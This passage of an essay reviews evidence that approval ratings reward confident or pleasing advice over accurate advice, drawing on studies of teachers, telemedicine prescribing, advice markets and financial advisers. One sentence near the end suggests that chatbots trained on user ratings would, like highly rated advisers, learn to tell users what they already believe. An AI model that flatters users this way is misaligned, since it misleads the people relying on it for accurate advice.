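In another physics course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of term explaining active learning, the evidence that it works, and the finding that it can feel worse than a lecture. By the end of term, more than 65% of students said their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had improved significantly, and 75% said the presentation had helped.

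This is encouraging but weak evidence. There was no comparison group, and students might have warmed to the classes over a semester anyway. The survey also measured their attitudes, not whether their feelings had become a better guide to what they had learned. A student could still feel lost after every active class but have learned to ignore that feeling, which would be a good result too.

Laboratory research suggests that mistaken impressions about memory are hard to correct. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) tested ways to correct several of them, including the impression that words in large print are easier to remember. Neither feedback about people's memory nor feedback about their judgements reliably worked. One treatment helped in the third experiment but failed in the fourth. The large-print illusion shrank over successive rounds, with or without feedback, when print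 size varied independently of a cue that did predict memory.

Giving people a good cue may therefore work better than warning them about a bad one. Deslauriers and colleagues similarly recommend an early exam that shows students how much they have actually learned.

### Do the best-rated teachers teach the most?

Deslauriers and colleagues worry that a superstar lecturer could win high ratings while teaching students less. This is hard to check at an ordinary university because students choose their teachers and teachers mark their own students' work.

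The US Air Force Academy avoids both problems. Carrell and West studied its introductory calculus course in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010). The registrar assigns students to professors at random. All sections follow the same syllabus and take the same exams, and the professors divide up the marking by question, so a generous marker can't favour their own class. Even humanities majors must then take further courses that build on calculus, including engineering.

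Carrell and West estimated how much each professor raised students' marks in calculus and in the later courses, then compared both effects with the professor's student ratings. The rank correlation between ratings and the effect on calculus marks was 0.36, but the correlation with the effect on later marks was −0.31. The professor whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Even higher ratings for the "amount you learned in the course" were associated with higher marks in calculus and lower marks afterwards.

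Professors had advance copies of the exam, so some may have taught to the test while others, often the more experienced ones, taught a broader course that helped students later. Carrell and West also suggest that students who got a disappointing calculus mark worked harder afterwards. If so, the badly rated professors helped their students later only because their poor teaching led the students to work harder.

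The effects are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average changes a student's marks by about 0.05 standard deviations, in calculus or in later courses. Random assignment shows only that professors affect marks. The link between ratings and later marks is a correlation across professors, and it is fairly uncertain. All six rating questions that Carrell and West report were negatively related to later marks, but only three of the relationships were significant at the 5% level.

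There is also some doubt whether the professors who raise calculus marks are the ones who lower later marks. The rank correlation between the two effects is −0.68, but the underlying statistical model implies a correlation of only about −0.15, with a margin of error wide enough to include almost any correlation.

The Air Force ratings tracked marks in the course itself, unlike the Harvard students' feelings. One possible reason is that the cadets rated a whole course and had learned from exams along the way how they were doing, while the Harvard students judged a single class before seeing any results.

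### Forty years of arguing about correlations

Researchers generally agree that the best way to test whether student ratings reflect learning is to compare sections of one course that have different teachers but the same final exam. If students learn more from highly rated teachers, the sections with higher ratings should have higher exam scores. *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (Cohen, 1981) pooled 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between a teacher's overall rating and students' achievement. This became the standard evidence that ratings reflect learning.

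Some of Cohen's details support that reading. The correlation was higher when an outsider marked the exams, so lenient marking by popular teachers doesn't explain it. But it was also higher when students knew their final grades before rating the teacher, which suggests that they were partly rating the grade.

In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) argue that the result came mostly from small studies. Two studies from 1953, each of five sections of introductory psychology, found correlations of about 0.9 and −0.8, a spread consistent with noise. With five sections, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report very large correlations. Large studies found little or no relationship.

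Uttl and colleagues reanalysed Cohen's data to allow for this and got a correlation of 0.27. A review by Clayson (2009) had found 0.33 when every study counted equally, but 0.13 when larger studies counted for more. Uttl and colleagues then pooled all the studies they could find, including newer ones, and found no significant correlation.

These numbers are easier to interpret as probabilities. Suppose a dean picks two teachers at random and guesses that the higher-rated one is the better teacher. If ratings and learning both follow bell curves with correlation r, the guess is right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

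| Estimate | Correlation | Chance that the better-rated teacher is better |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 0.43 | 64% |
| Clayson, all studies equal | 0.33 | 61% |
| Uttl and colleagues, Cohen's data adjusted | 0.27 | 59% |
| Clayson, larger studies count for more | 0.13 | 54% |
| No relationship | 0 | 50% |

Even if Cohen was right, the dean would be wrong more than a third of the time. The title of the paper by Uttl and colleagues says that ratings and learning "are not related", which is a slightly stronger claim than finding no significant correlation. But on any of these estimates, a university that promotes one teacher over another because of slightly better ratings is doing little better than tossing a coin.

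A correlation near zero means that ratings depend mostly on something other than teaching quality, not that bad teaching raises them. The evidence that good teaching lowers ratings comes largely from the Air Force study and, less directly, from the Harvard experiment.

### Five stars for an antibiotic

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient with a cold wants antibiotics. Antibiotics don't work on viruses, which cause most colds, but they can cause side effects and they encourage resistant bacteria.

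Kathryn Martinez of the Cleveland Clinic and her colleagues studied 8,437 video appointments with an American telemedicine company for respiratory infections. According to KLCC's *Patients Give Doctors High Marks For Prescribing Antibiotics For Common Sniffles* (2018), doctors prescribed antibiotics in 66% of the appointments, about twice the rate that an outside paediatrician thought appropriate. Receiving an antibiotic was more strongly associated with patients' ratings than anything else the researchers measured. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a similar result for more than 12,000 children's appointments.

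In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis at a company that trains its doctors to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and to explain why. They looked at 47,695 rated visits for bronchitis and upper respiratory infections, excluding patients with another condition that might justify antibiotics. The average star ratings in the last column are calculated from their counts of each rating.

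| What the patient received | Five stars, Martinez | Five stars, Kambam | One star, Kambam | Average stars, Kambam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% | 2.4% | 4.83 |
| Another drug | 86% | 95.6% | 0.4% | 4.93 |
| An antibiotic | 90% | 97.7% | 0.1% | 4.97 |

Neither study assigned prescriptions at random, so differences between patients may explain some of the gap. But the drugs' effects can't explain it in the second study, because patients gave their ratings immediately after the visit, before any pill could have worked, and had conditions for which antibiotics are never recommended. They were apparently rating the prescription itself, or the sense that the doctor had taken them seriously.

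Kambam and colleagues wonder whether such small differences matter when nearly everyone gives five stars. They might, because patients choosing a doctor often distinguish between 4.7 and 4.9 stars, according to Martinez's team. If the averages in the table reflect how patients react, a doctor who never prescribed anything would be rated 0.14 stars lower than one who always prescribed antibiotics. Doctors could avoid most of that loss by prescribing a cough medicine or nasal spray instead of antibiotics, which would lower their ratings by only about 0.03 stars.

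Doctors at this company prescribed antibiotics in only 14.8% of visits. Their rate for upper respiratory infections was almost 75% lower than published telemedicine rates, and their rate for bronchitis was 50% lower. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish that the training caused these low rates, but it shows that doctors can prescribe far fewer antibiotics and still get excellent ratings. Longer visits got slightly better ratings, whether or not the patient received a prescription.

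### Do ratings change what doctors do?

The studies above show that patients give higher ratings to doctors who prescribe. That doctors prescribe because of ratings is a separate claim, which Martinez offers only as a possibility. Doctors may also prescribe to save time, since prescribing an antibiotic took about 20 seconds less than not prescribing one.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites two studies that provide some indirect evidence. In a randomised trial that didn't involve ratings, patients' requests for advertised antidepressants strongly influenced what doctors prescribed. The other study found a correlation: doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order unnecessary scans for back pain.

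Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues (2024), in *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors*, found that children were less likely to get antibiotics in a video visit with their own primary care practice than with a commercial company. This would fit with companies prescribing to please the customers they compete for. But a family doctor also knows the child and can easily see them again, which could also explain the difference, and the study didn't measure ratings. Telemedicine itself doesn't seem to increase prescribing. In *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections* (2026), which covered 694 American clinics, children got antibiotics in 34.6% of video visits and 46.8% of in-person visits.

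Doctors may also prescribe antibiotics to please patients who would be just as satisfied without them. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* surveyed roughly 2,500 patients with a cough in several countries. About 95% were satisfied, and patients who got antibiotics were no more satisfied overall than those who didn't. Only patients who had hoped for antibiotics minded going without. But the clinician's perception that a patient wanted antibiotics predicted prescribing much more strongly (odds ratio 12) than the patient's actual hopes did (2.5).

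The clinicians were also poor at telling which patients were unhappy. They thought 93% of patients were satisfied, which was close to the actual share, but their guesses about individual patients matched the patients' own answers hardly more often than chance. This counts against the idea that advisers who see clients' reactions all day learn to read them well. Polite patients may not show their dissatisfaction.

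### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

Fenton and colleagues used a national survey of 51,946 American adults to compare each person's satisfaction as a patient in one year with the medical care they received the next. They also tracked deaths among 36,428 of these people over an average of 3.9 years.

Compared with the least satisfied quarter of patients, the most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. They were slightly more likely to be admitted to hospital, and their risk of death was 26% higher. These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, health, previous medical care and other factors.

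One explanation is that doctors please patients by giving them treatment they don't need, which sometimes harms them. Another is that very ill people rely on and appreciate their doctors more. Fenton and colleagues tested the second explanation by leaving out patients who had poor health and several chronic diseases, and the extra risk rose to 44%. This is evidence against it, but only to the extent that the survey accurately identified seriously ill patients.

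There are good reasons to doubt that satisfaction, or the treatment that produces it, caused the deaths. The risk didn't rise steadily with satisfaction. It was 8% higher in the second quarter and 2% higher in the third, neither of which is distinguishable from zero, and then jumped in the top quarter. Fenton and colleagues measured satisfaction mainly by asking whether doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, none of which seems likely to cause deaths.

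The size of the effect is also suspicious, as the physician Brenda Sirovich pointed out in a commentary quoted in the MetaFilter post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*. About 1% of the patients died each year, so a 26% higher risk means roughly one extra death a year among 400 very satisfied patients. Those 400 would include only about four extra people admitted to hospital, so if hospital treatment caused the extra deaths, it would have to kill about one in four of those extra people. Extra drugs could account for some deaths, but it seems more likely that the most satisfied patients differed in ways the survey missed. The true effect could also be much smaller, since the margin of error runs from 5% to 53%.

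The link with spending is easier to believe, but it is also a correlation. Some people may be inclined both to like their doctors and to accept more treatment.

### What patients can judge

Patient satisfaction sometimes goes with good care. Stein and colleagues (2015), cited by Kambam and colleagues, surveyed 4,605 hospitals and found that patients' perceptions of care were associated with its quality. Satisfied patients are also more likely to follow their doctor's recommendations, which helps if the recommendations are good. But Fenton and colleagues cite a study of vulnerable older patients whose ratings were not associated with the technical quality of their care.

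Patients can judge whether a doctor listened and explained things clearly, but few can tell whether they needed an antibiotic. Doctors can often satisfy patients without prescribing one. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a review, reports lower satisfaction at practices that prescribe few antibiotics, but high satisfaction among patients who receive information and reassurance. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors refused patients' requests but kept them satisfied by taking their concerns seriously. Such conversations take longer, however.

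Martinez's team suggests leaving visits for respiratory infections out of doctors' overall ratings. Patients could still rate their other visits, but refusing to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold would no longer lower a doctor's overall rating.

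## Experiments in which advisers sell their guesses

Star ratings for doctors and teachers reflect many things besides their confidence. To isolate the effect of confidence, psychologists have set up small advice markets in the laboratory, where they know every right answer and can record how sure each adviser claims to be.

Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011) reports three experiments in which advisers sold their guesses. New Scientist described one of them in a 2009 article, reposted by Crossing Wall Street as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing strangers' weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before choosing, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's guess. Clients of real consultants also often hear a pitch before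 they pay for the report.

The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

In another experiment, each adviser had a single customer, who could only buy or decline. These advisers were still overconfident, and their overconfidence still helped them sell, but their answers no longer grew more precise from round to round. Wanting a sale seems to be enough to produce some overconfidence, and competition with other advisers increases it.

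An invented example shows how competition might lead advisers to overstate their accuracy. Suppose four advisers are each right 60% of the time, say so, and share the customers equally. If one of them starts claiming 80%, she takes customers from the other three until they claim 80% too. Each adviser then has a quarter of the market again and nobody's advice has improved, but customers who believe the claims are 20 percentage points too confident. In the third experiment, competition drove overconfidence even when the advisers differed in quality, so being better than their rivals may not free advisers from this pressure.

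Moore partly defends the buyers. People who know more about a subject tend to give more precise answers, so following the most confident adviser often makes sense.

### Preferring the overconfident adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisers predicted the same direction for each of 24 stocks and both were right about 18, but the overconfident adviser was 15 percentage points surer. If the calibrated adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the other gave it 80%.

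In all three of Price and Stone's experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. His confidence made them think he knew more. In the third experiment, his confidence also affected how many correct calls they thought he had made, although both advisers had made the same calls. Price and Stone called this tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge the "confidence heuristic."

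Sah and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation. The overconfident adviser's forecast was closer to the outcome on each of the 18 stocks that moved as predicted, so a student who compared the advisers stock by stock would have favoured him 18 to 6. His six misses were worse than the other adviser's, but that is hard to see without adding up the whole record. Even then the difference looks small. If the other adviser was perfectly calibrated, 15 extra points of confidence would worsen the overconfident adviser's Brier score by only about 0.02.

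### Witnesses who get something wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that sounding sure can backfire, so people do not simply follow the confidence heuristic. Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*.

In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted to being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also mistakenly claimed that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when the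 prosecution witness was uncertain and made the mistake as when the witness was confident and made none.

In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness more, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they believed the unsure witness more.

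MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney developed this into the *calibration hypothesis* in a 2008 paper. It holds that people presume someone's confidence is justified when they know nothing else about that person. Once they see how well the person's confidence matches their accuracy, they judge by that instead. The hypothesis therefore makes different predictions from the confidence heuristic only when there is evidence about past accuracy.

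### When checking costs something

Sah and colleagues suspected that the two lines of research produced different results because checking was easy for Tenney's participants and hard for Price and Stone's. They tested this by returning to the weight-guessing task.

In the first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, saw head-and-shoulders photographs and divided their confidence about each person's weight among ten-pound ranges from 90 to 230 pounds. An adviser then named one range and said how sure he was of it, and the participants could revise their estimates. The participants believed the advisers had seen full-body photographs. More accurate estimates gave participants a better chance of winning $100.

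The advisers were fictional, so the experimenters could set confidence and accuracy separately. Some advisers were about 95% sure every time and others about 30%. Some chose the correct weight range for all of the first five people, and others missed by two to four ranges each time. Participants learned the true weight after each of these guesses. At the end, they rated their adviser on competence, trustworthiness, reliability and other qualities.

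The second experiment had 377 participants and used five photographs. One group received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, another could buy it, and a third received none. The table shows the average ratings out of 5 when feedback was free.

| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
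| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

People in both experiments cared mostly about accuracy. They rated confident advisers who were wrong lowest, as the calibration hypothesis predicts, but they weren't exactly rewarding calibration. They rated the adviser who was unsure and right almost as highly as the confident adviser who was right, and in the second experiment the difference could easily be chance. Yet the unsure adviser was badly calibrated, because a well-calibrated adviser who claims to be 30% sure will be right five times running only about once in 400 attempts.

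Ratings also differ from influence, which Sah and colleagues measured as

|final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

A score of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means the participant adopted it. In the first experiment, people moved 0.84 of the way towards advisers who had been right and 0.54 of the way towards advisers who had just been wrong five times in a row. The second figure is high, even for advisers who had supposedly seen a better photograph. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference.

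Confidence mattered much more in the second experiment when feedback was missing or cost money.

| Feedback on accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unsure advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, unlike the other two. People without feedback had some reservations about the confident advisers, giving them an average rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 that confident advisers received when people could see they were right. But people without feedback still followed the confident advisers almost completely.

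Feedback cost one lottery ticket per photograph, and participants could win at most two tickets on each. Only 44% of those who could buy feedback did. They bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was unsure and 0.63 times when he was confident. Those who never bought feedback moved their guesses 83% of the way towards those of confident advisers and 42% towards those of unsure ones. Among buyers, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved. But participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

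Declining to buy feedback was often sensible, because the price was high and the feedback came after the participant's final estimate, so it could only help with later photographs. Checking the unsure adviser first also makes sense if you presume that confidence is justified, because someone who is right 95% of the time hardly needs checking. But people then fail to check the advisers who would mislead them most if that presumption were false.

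### Do advisers exaggerate on purpose?

Advisers might sincerely overrate their own guesses, or they might claim more confidence than they feel. *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2022) compared advisers with people who made the same predictions in private.

In the first of his five studies, 216 online workers saw a year of monthly prices for each of ten stocks. They predicted whether each stock would be above or below a reference price a month later, and gave their confidence from 50% to 100%. Advisers showed their confidence to a partner, who decided whether to buy the prediction, and each sale earned the adviser a ticket in a $50 draw. The partner was really a program based on the choices of 101 human buyers. In the first round, higher confidence made a sale more likely. After that, if an adviser's previous prediction had been wrong, each point of confidence in it cut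 the odds of a sale by 5%. If the previous prediction had been correct, higher confidence in it did not raise the odds.

These advisers were more overconfident than the people working in private, and they still were in the tenth and last round. If advisers were overconfident only because customers liked it, they should have become more cautious than the private group. Participants as a whole were 81% confident and 53% accurate, which is little better than tossing a coin. After a mistake, people in the private group became slightly less overconfident and advisers did not change, but the evidence for this difference between the groups is weak.

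Van Zant concludes that advisers exaggerate their confidence to promote themselves, and continue even when it stops working. In later experiments, they claimed more confidence than they privately held when it was obvious that others would judge their competence and when looking competent served their interests. Neither self-deception nor a sincere wish to help explained this.

However, deliberate exaggeration accounted for only a small part of the overconfidence. The advisers' average confidence was about 82%, and the private group's works out at roughly 79%. The private group was already overconfident by around 26 points, so having an audience added only about three more.

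The advisers also had little to learn from. There were only ten rounds, luck played a part in each, and advisers made a sale in only about a third of them. It is unclear from the data whether advisers still exaggerated more than the private group when the link between their confident mistakes and lost sales happened to be strong. Someone who sells advice for years might learn from the experience.

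Radzevick and Moore call the harm that customers suffer from overconfident advice "largely self-inflicted", because customers reward confidence and don't punish mistakes enough. Van Zant's results suggest that customers who correct both habits may keep getting overconfident advice, at least for a while.

### How to sound unsure

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants and found that whether advisers lose business by admitting uncertainty depends on how they admit it. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another.

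Most participants who had to choose between two advisers picked the one whose advice included some uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was the word "probably", which people disliked when a confident-seeming adviser added it to a prediction.

"I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win" may express the same degree of doubt as "the home team has a 60% chance", but it sounds like someone who doesn't know much about the sport, while the percentage sounds like someone who knows that games are unpredictable. The Weather Channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain for fear of looking ignorant, but viewers may not have taken that forecast as a sign of ignorance.

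Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether people act on uncertain advice, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Most of the studies were about sport. In some, people predicted the total points in American football games and then saw a statistical model's forecast. One group saw only the model's best guess, such as 45 points, while the other also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, with a bonus for accuracy.

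In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The result did not depend on the width of the range, the quality of the advice or whether people knew the adviser's record. This may be because a range lets people see when their own guess is unreasonable. For example, someone who has predicted 70 points and hears the adviser say "between 30 and 60" can see that it may be wise to switch.

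This is good news for honest advisers, but it doesn't contradict the experiment in which advisers sold guesses of strangers' weights. Gaertig and Simmons compared a best guess with the same guess plus a range, while Radzevick and Moore's buyers compared several advisers, some more precise than others. People could easily prefer an honest range to no range and still prefer a rival's narrower range to the honest one. The ranges in the football studies also came from real data, and usually from a model rather than an adviser earning a commission.

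Listeners also differ in how they interpret confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. People who did badly took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation allowed certainty. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if it was lower on average. This cue is sensible because an adviser who is equally sure of everything probably can't tell the easy cases from the hard ones.

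Confidence that an adviser expresses nonverbally may be harder to punish. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared verbal and nonverbal expressions of confidence. Meikle explains in Mendoza College of Business' *Research* (2018) that overconfident candidates who expressed their confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted choice even after people learned of their overconfidence. This is probably because people can check a claim like "I'm 95% sure", but not a firm voice or a relaxed posture.

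### When a market corrects overconfidence

Sah and colleagues' experiments suggest that overconfidence stops benefiting advisers when buyers learn the outcomes quickly and for free. But Radzevick and Moore's buyers also knew something about which advisers had been wrong, and they still favored the more confident ones. One likely reason for the difference is that Sah and colleagues gave each participant a single adviser, so participants couldn't switch to one who sounded more confident.

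The overconfidence in Sah and colleagues' experiments was also blatant. A well-calibrated adviser who is 95% sure each time would be wrong five times in a row about three times in ten million. Ordinary overconfidence takes much longer to detect. Suppose an adviser claims to be 90% sure of every prediction, and a client wonders whether the true figure is only 75%. Each correct prediction shifts the odds towards the adviser's claim by a factor of 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. Each mistake shifts them against it by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5. After 18 correct predictions and 6 mistakes, the record of Price and Stone's advisers, the odds have moved against the claim by a factor of

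2.5⁶ / 1.2¹⁸ ≈ 9.

If the true figure is 75%, the factor takes about 32 predictions on average to reach 20. Few people hire the same surgeon, lawyer or pension adviser that many times.

Someone who collects results from many clients could check advisers' accuracy, as researchers have done with weather forecasts, and publish the record. Accurate advisers would have a reason to help. In Sah and colleagues' second experiment, people rated the confident adviser much higher when they could see he was right than when they had to take his word for it. If accurate advisers publish their records, buyers can reasonably be suspicious of those who don't.

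Adding more advisers does not replace this kind of checking. In a paper on securities analysts, Jin concludes that moderate competition between the analysts covering a security is best, because competition produces more information in total but also further distorts their reports.

Buyers also have to judge the adviser's quality, and many don't. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) ran a laboratory market in which 307 people guessed the colour of a ball from a jar. In one version, the jar held seven green balls and three blue ones. Each participant had a computerised adviser that was equally likely to be always right or right half the time. The first piece of advice was free, and participants could buy a second.

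A perfect adviser says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. If the two types are equally likely, someone who hears "green" should put the chance that the adviser is perfect at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. After "blue" the chance is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 38%, which is too low for the second piece of advice to be worth buying. Economists have argued that experts will exploit this reasoning by telling people what they already expect, in order to look competent.

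Participants were no more likely to buy again from an adviser that had said "green", so saying it to win repeat buyers would not have worked here. About half did not change their opinion of the adviser's quality. Participants still mostly followed the advice. After a correct guess, many tended to repeat their decision to buy advice or go without, even though every round brought a new adviser.

Agreeing with customers did not attract more of them, which counts against the idea that agreement always benefits advisers. But people aren't attached to their beliefs about a jar of balls, and they may feel differently about advice on an investment strategy they already believe in.

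## Financial advisers and what their clients already believe

Clients often come to a financial adviser with opinions about how to invest, some of which would earn the adviser more money than others. An adviser who only wanted to please would agree with all of them, while one who only wanted fees would agree with just the profitable ones. Researchers can't tell from ordinary meetings which kind is more common, because clients and advisers partly choose each other. A fair test requires the researcher to assign the client's opinions.

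For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained visitors posing as clients to real financial advisers. *Redefining “Suitable” Financial Advice* (2018), a summary by ideas42, a non-profit that worked on the study, reports 284 visits between April and August 2008. The advisers worked at banks, brokerages and advisory firms open to the average saver, and normally earned fees on what they sold, regardless of how it performed. Visitors filled in a survey within 24 hours of each meeting.

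### Four portfolios

The researchers randomly varied the portfolio each visitor claimed to own. The main choice was between index funds, which copy a whole market cheaply, and actively managed funds, whose managers charge more to pick investments. Most academic research favours index funds for ordinary savers.

| The visitor's portfolio | What would help the client | What would pay the adviser |
|---|---|---|
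| 30% in sectors that had recently done well, and wanting more like them | Not chasing past returns | Agreeing, and earning fees on the trades |
| 30% in the shares of the visitor's employer | Selling some, since one bad year could cost the client both job and savings | Disagreeing, and earning fees on the sale |
| Index funds | Keeping them | Disagreeing, and selling something dearer |
| Cash, with no particular opinion | Investing it | Investing it |

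Fees matter because they compound. ideas42 estimates that conflicted advice costs about one percentage point of return a year. Over 30 years, $100,000 grows to about $432,000 at 5% a year but only $324,000 at 4%.

If advisers were simply flattering their clients, they would have supported all of these portfolios about equally. They didn't. Schoar (2025), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, a talk at MIT, gives results from an enlarged audit of 456 visits in the Boston and New York areas. Compared with clients who were chasing returns, advisers were 28 percentage points less likely to encourage clients with index funds to buy more of them, and 40 points more likely to discourage them. They were also 17 points less likely to encourage clients to buy more of their employer's shares. (They discouraged it more often too, by 11 points, but that difference could be chance.)

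Advisers opposed a client's mistake when they earned money by correcting it, were less critical of a mistake that earned them money, and argued against the portfolio that was already good. They recommended actively managed funds in half of all visits and index funds in a tenth.

A commission is an approval signal because the adviser earns it only if the client says yes. But some products pay larger commissions than others, so the adviser has a reason to change the client's mind as well as to please the client. Some of the apparent pandering in the return-chasing meetings was therefore probably salesmanship that happened to match the client's opinion.

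Even so, advisers openly encouraged clients to do more of what they were already doing in only 13% of visits, and suggested a change in 67%. ideas42's claim that most advisers supported the misconceptions that earned them commissions is probably too strong. The difference between portfolios is better supported.

Although the visitors had some training in finance, they said after 70% of the visits that they would go back to the adviser with their own money.

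### Do clients punish disagreement?

Advisers could reply that they have little choice, because clients reject advice that contradicts their beliefs. In *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, Schoar and Sun (2025) report a randomised trial of how clients respond to advice. They ran it in 2012 with 521 people from the Boston area.

Participants first ranked seven elements of an investment strategy, such as diversification, low fees, picking good stocks and timing the market. Schoar and Sun turned the rankings into a score from −4 (strongly in favour of active investing) to +4 (strongly in favour of index investing). Each participant then watched an actor in professional dress recommend one of the two strategies for about five minutes. Real advisers had helped with the scripts, which contained no false information but used facts selectively. The actor recommending active funds said that the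 best-performing funds are often active, while the one recommending index funds said that index funds do better on average.

People agreed modestly less with advice that contradicted their earlier view. The difference was 0.64 points on a nine-point scale, a little over a third of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 60% of the time, a randomly chosen person who heard advice that matched their view would rate it higher than someone who heard advice that contradicted theirs.

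Advice that contradicted people's views still shifted them. Among people who had favoured active investing, those who saw the video arguing for index funds moved about three points further towards index investing than those who saw the video arguing for active funds. When the video matched what people already thought, most scores barely changed.

Each participant also chose a fund, knowing that one of them might win $3,000 invested in the fund they chose. Each index fund on offer had a matching active fund with about the same risk and return after fees. The table shows the percentage who chose an index fund.

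| Earlier view | Saw the video for active funds | Saw the video for index funds |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured active investing | 25% | 81% |
| Favoured index investing | 49% | 94% |

A five-minute video made more difference to the choice than the opinion people had walked in with.

An adviser's rating can therefore be a poor measure of the adviser's influence, let alone accuracy. The people who gave higher ratings had mostly heard what they already believed and changed their minds little, while those who did change their minds gave lower ratings. A firm that promoted advisers on their ratings would tend to reward those who didn't change their clients' minds, and the same worry applies to chatbots trained on users' ratings.

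This finding has limits, because people who already agree with a video have less room to move towards it. Anyone who gets an extreme score on a rough questionnaire will also tend to score nearer the middle next time, with or without advice. Neither effect can explain the fund choices, though, because Schoar and Sun assigned the videos at random within each group.

In another part of the trial, some of the actors said they earned a flat fee and others said they earned commission. Participants rated the flat-fee advisers' recommendations 0.55 points higher and also moved further towards them, by 1.7 points on the belief scale compared with 0.94 for the commission advisers. So people discount advice from someone with a reason to sell, at least when that person discloses this at the start of the meeting.

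A good rating also did not guarantee repeat business, which matters to an adviser who earns money only when clients return. People who favoured index investing gave high marks to the adviser who recommended it, but they were no more willing to return with their own money than people who favoured active investing and heard it praised. Schoar and Sun infer from this that recommending index funds is unlikely to be profitable.

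### Knowing about finance, and feeling that one does

Schoar and Sun asked participants eight financial literacy questions and counted those who got at least six right, roughly half the sample, as highly literate. The table shows how far people's scores moved, on average, towards a video that contradicted their beliefs.

| Financial literacy | Towards index investing | Towards active investing |
|---|---|---|
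| High | 2.8 points | 0.85 points |
| Low | 3.3 points | 2.3 points |

Financially literate people accepted the better advice and mostly resisted the worse. Schoar and Sun compared the groups and found that the video for active funds had no detectable effect on literate people who had favoured index investing. Less literate people followed whichever video they saw, and rated all the advice similarly whether or not it matched their existing beliefs.

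This means an adviser can talk a novice out of a bad idea or, if dishonest, a good one. Less literate participants did have one defence: they looked more closely at how the adviser earned money. That makes sense for someone who can't judge the argument, but it depends on the adviser being open about pay. In the audit, advisers brought up fees unprompted in 60% of visits, and ideas42 says they routinely played down the fees on managed funds.

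Confidence had a different effect from knowledge. Schoar and Sun asked people to rate their own knowledge of investing, then removed the part of the rating that their test scores could explain. The remainder was a rough measure of overconfidence. People one standard deviation above average on this measure moved about 15% less towards the advice they heard.

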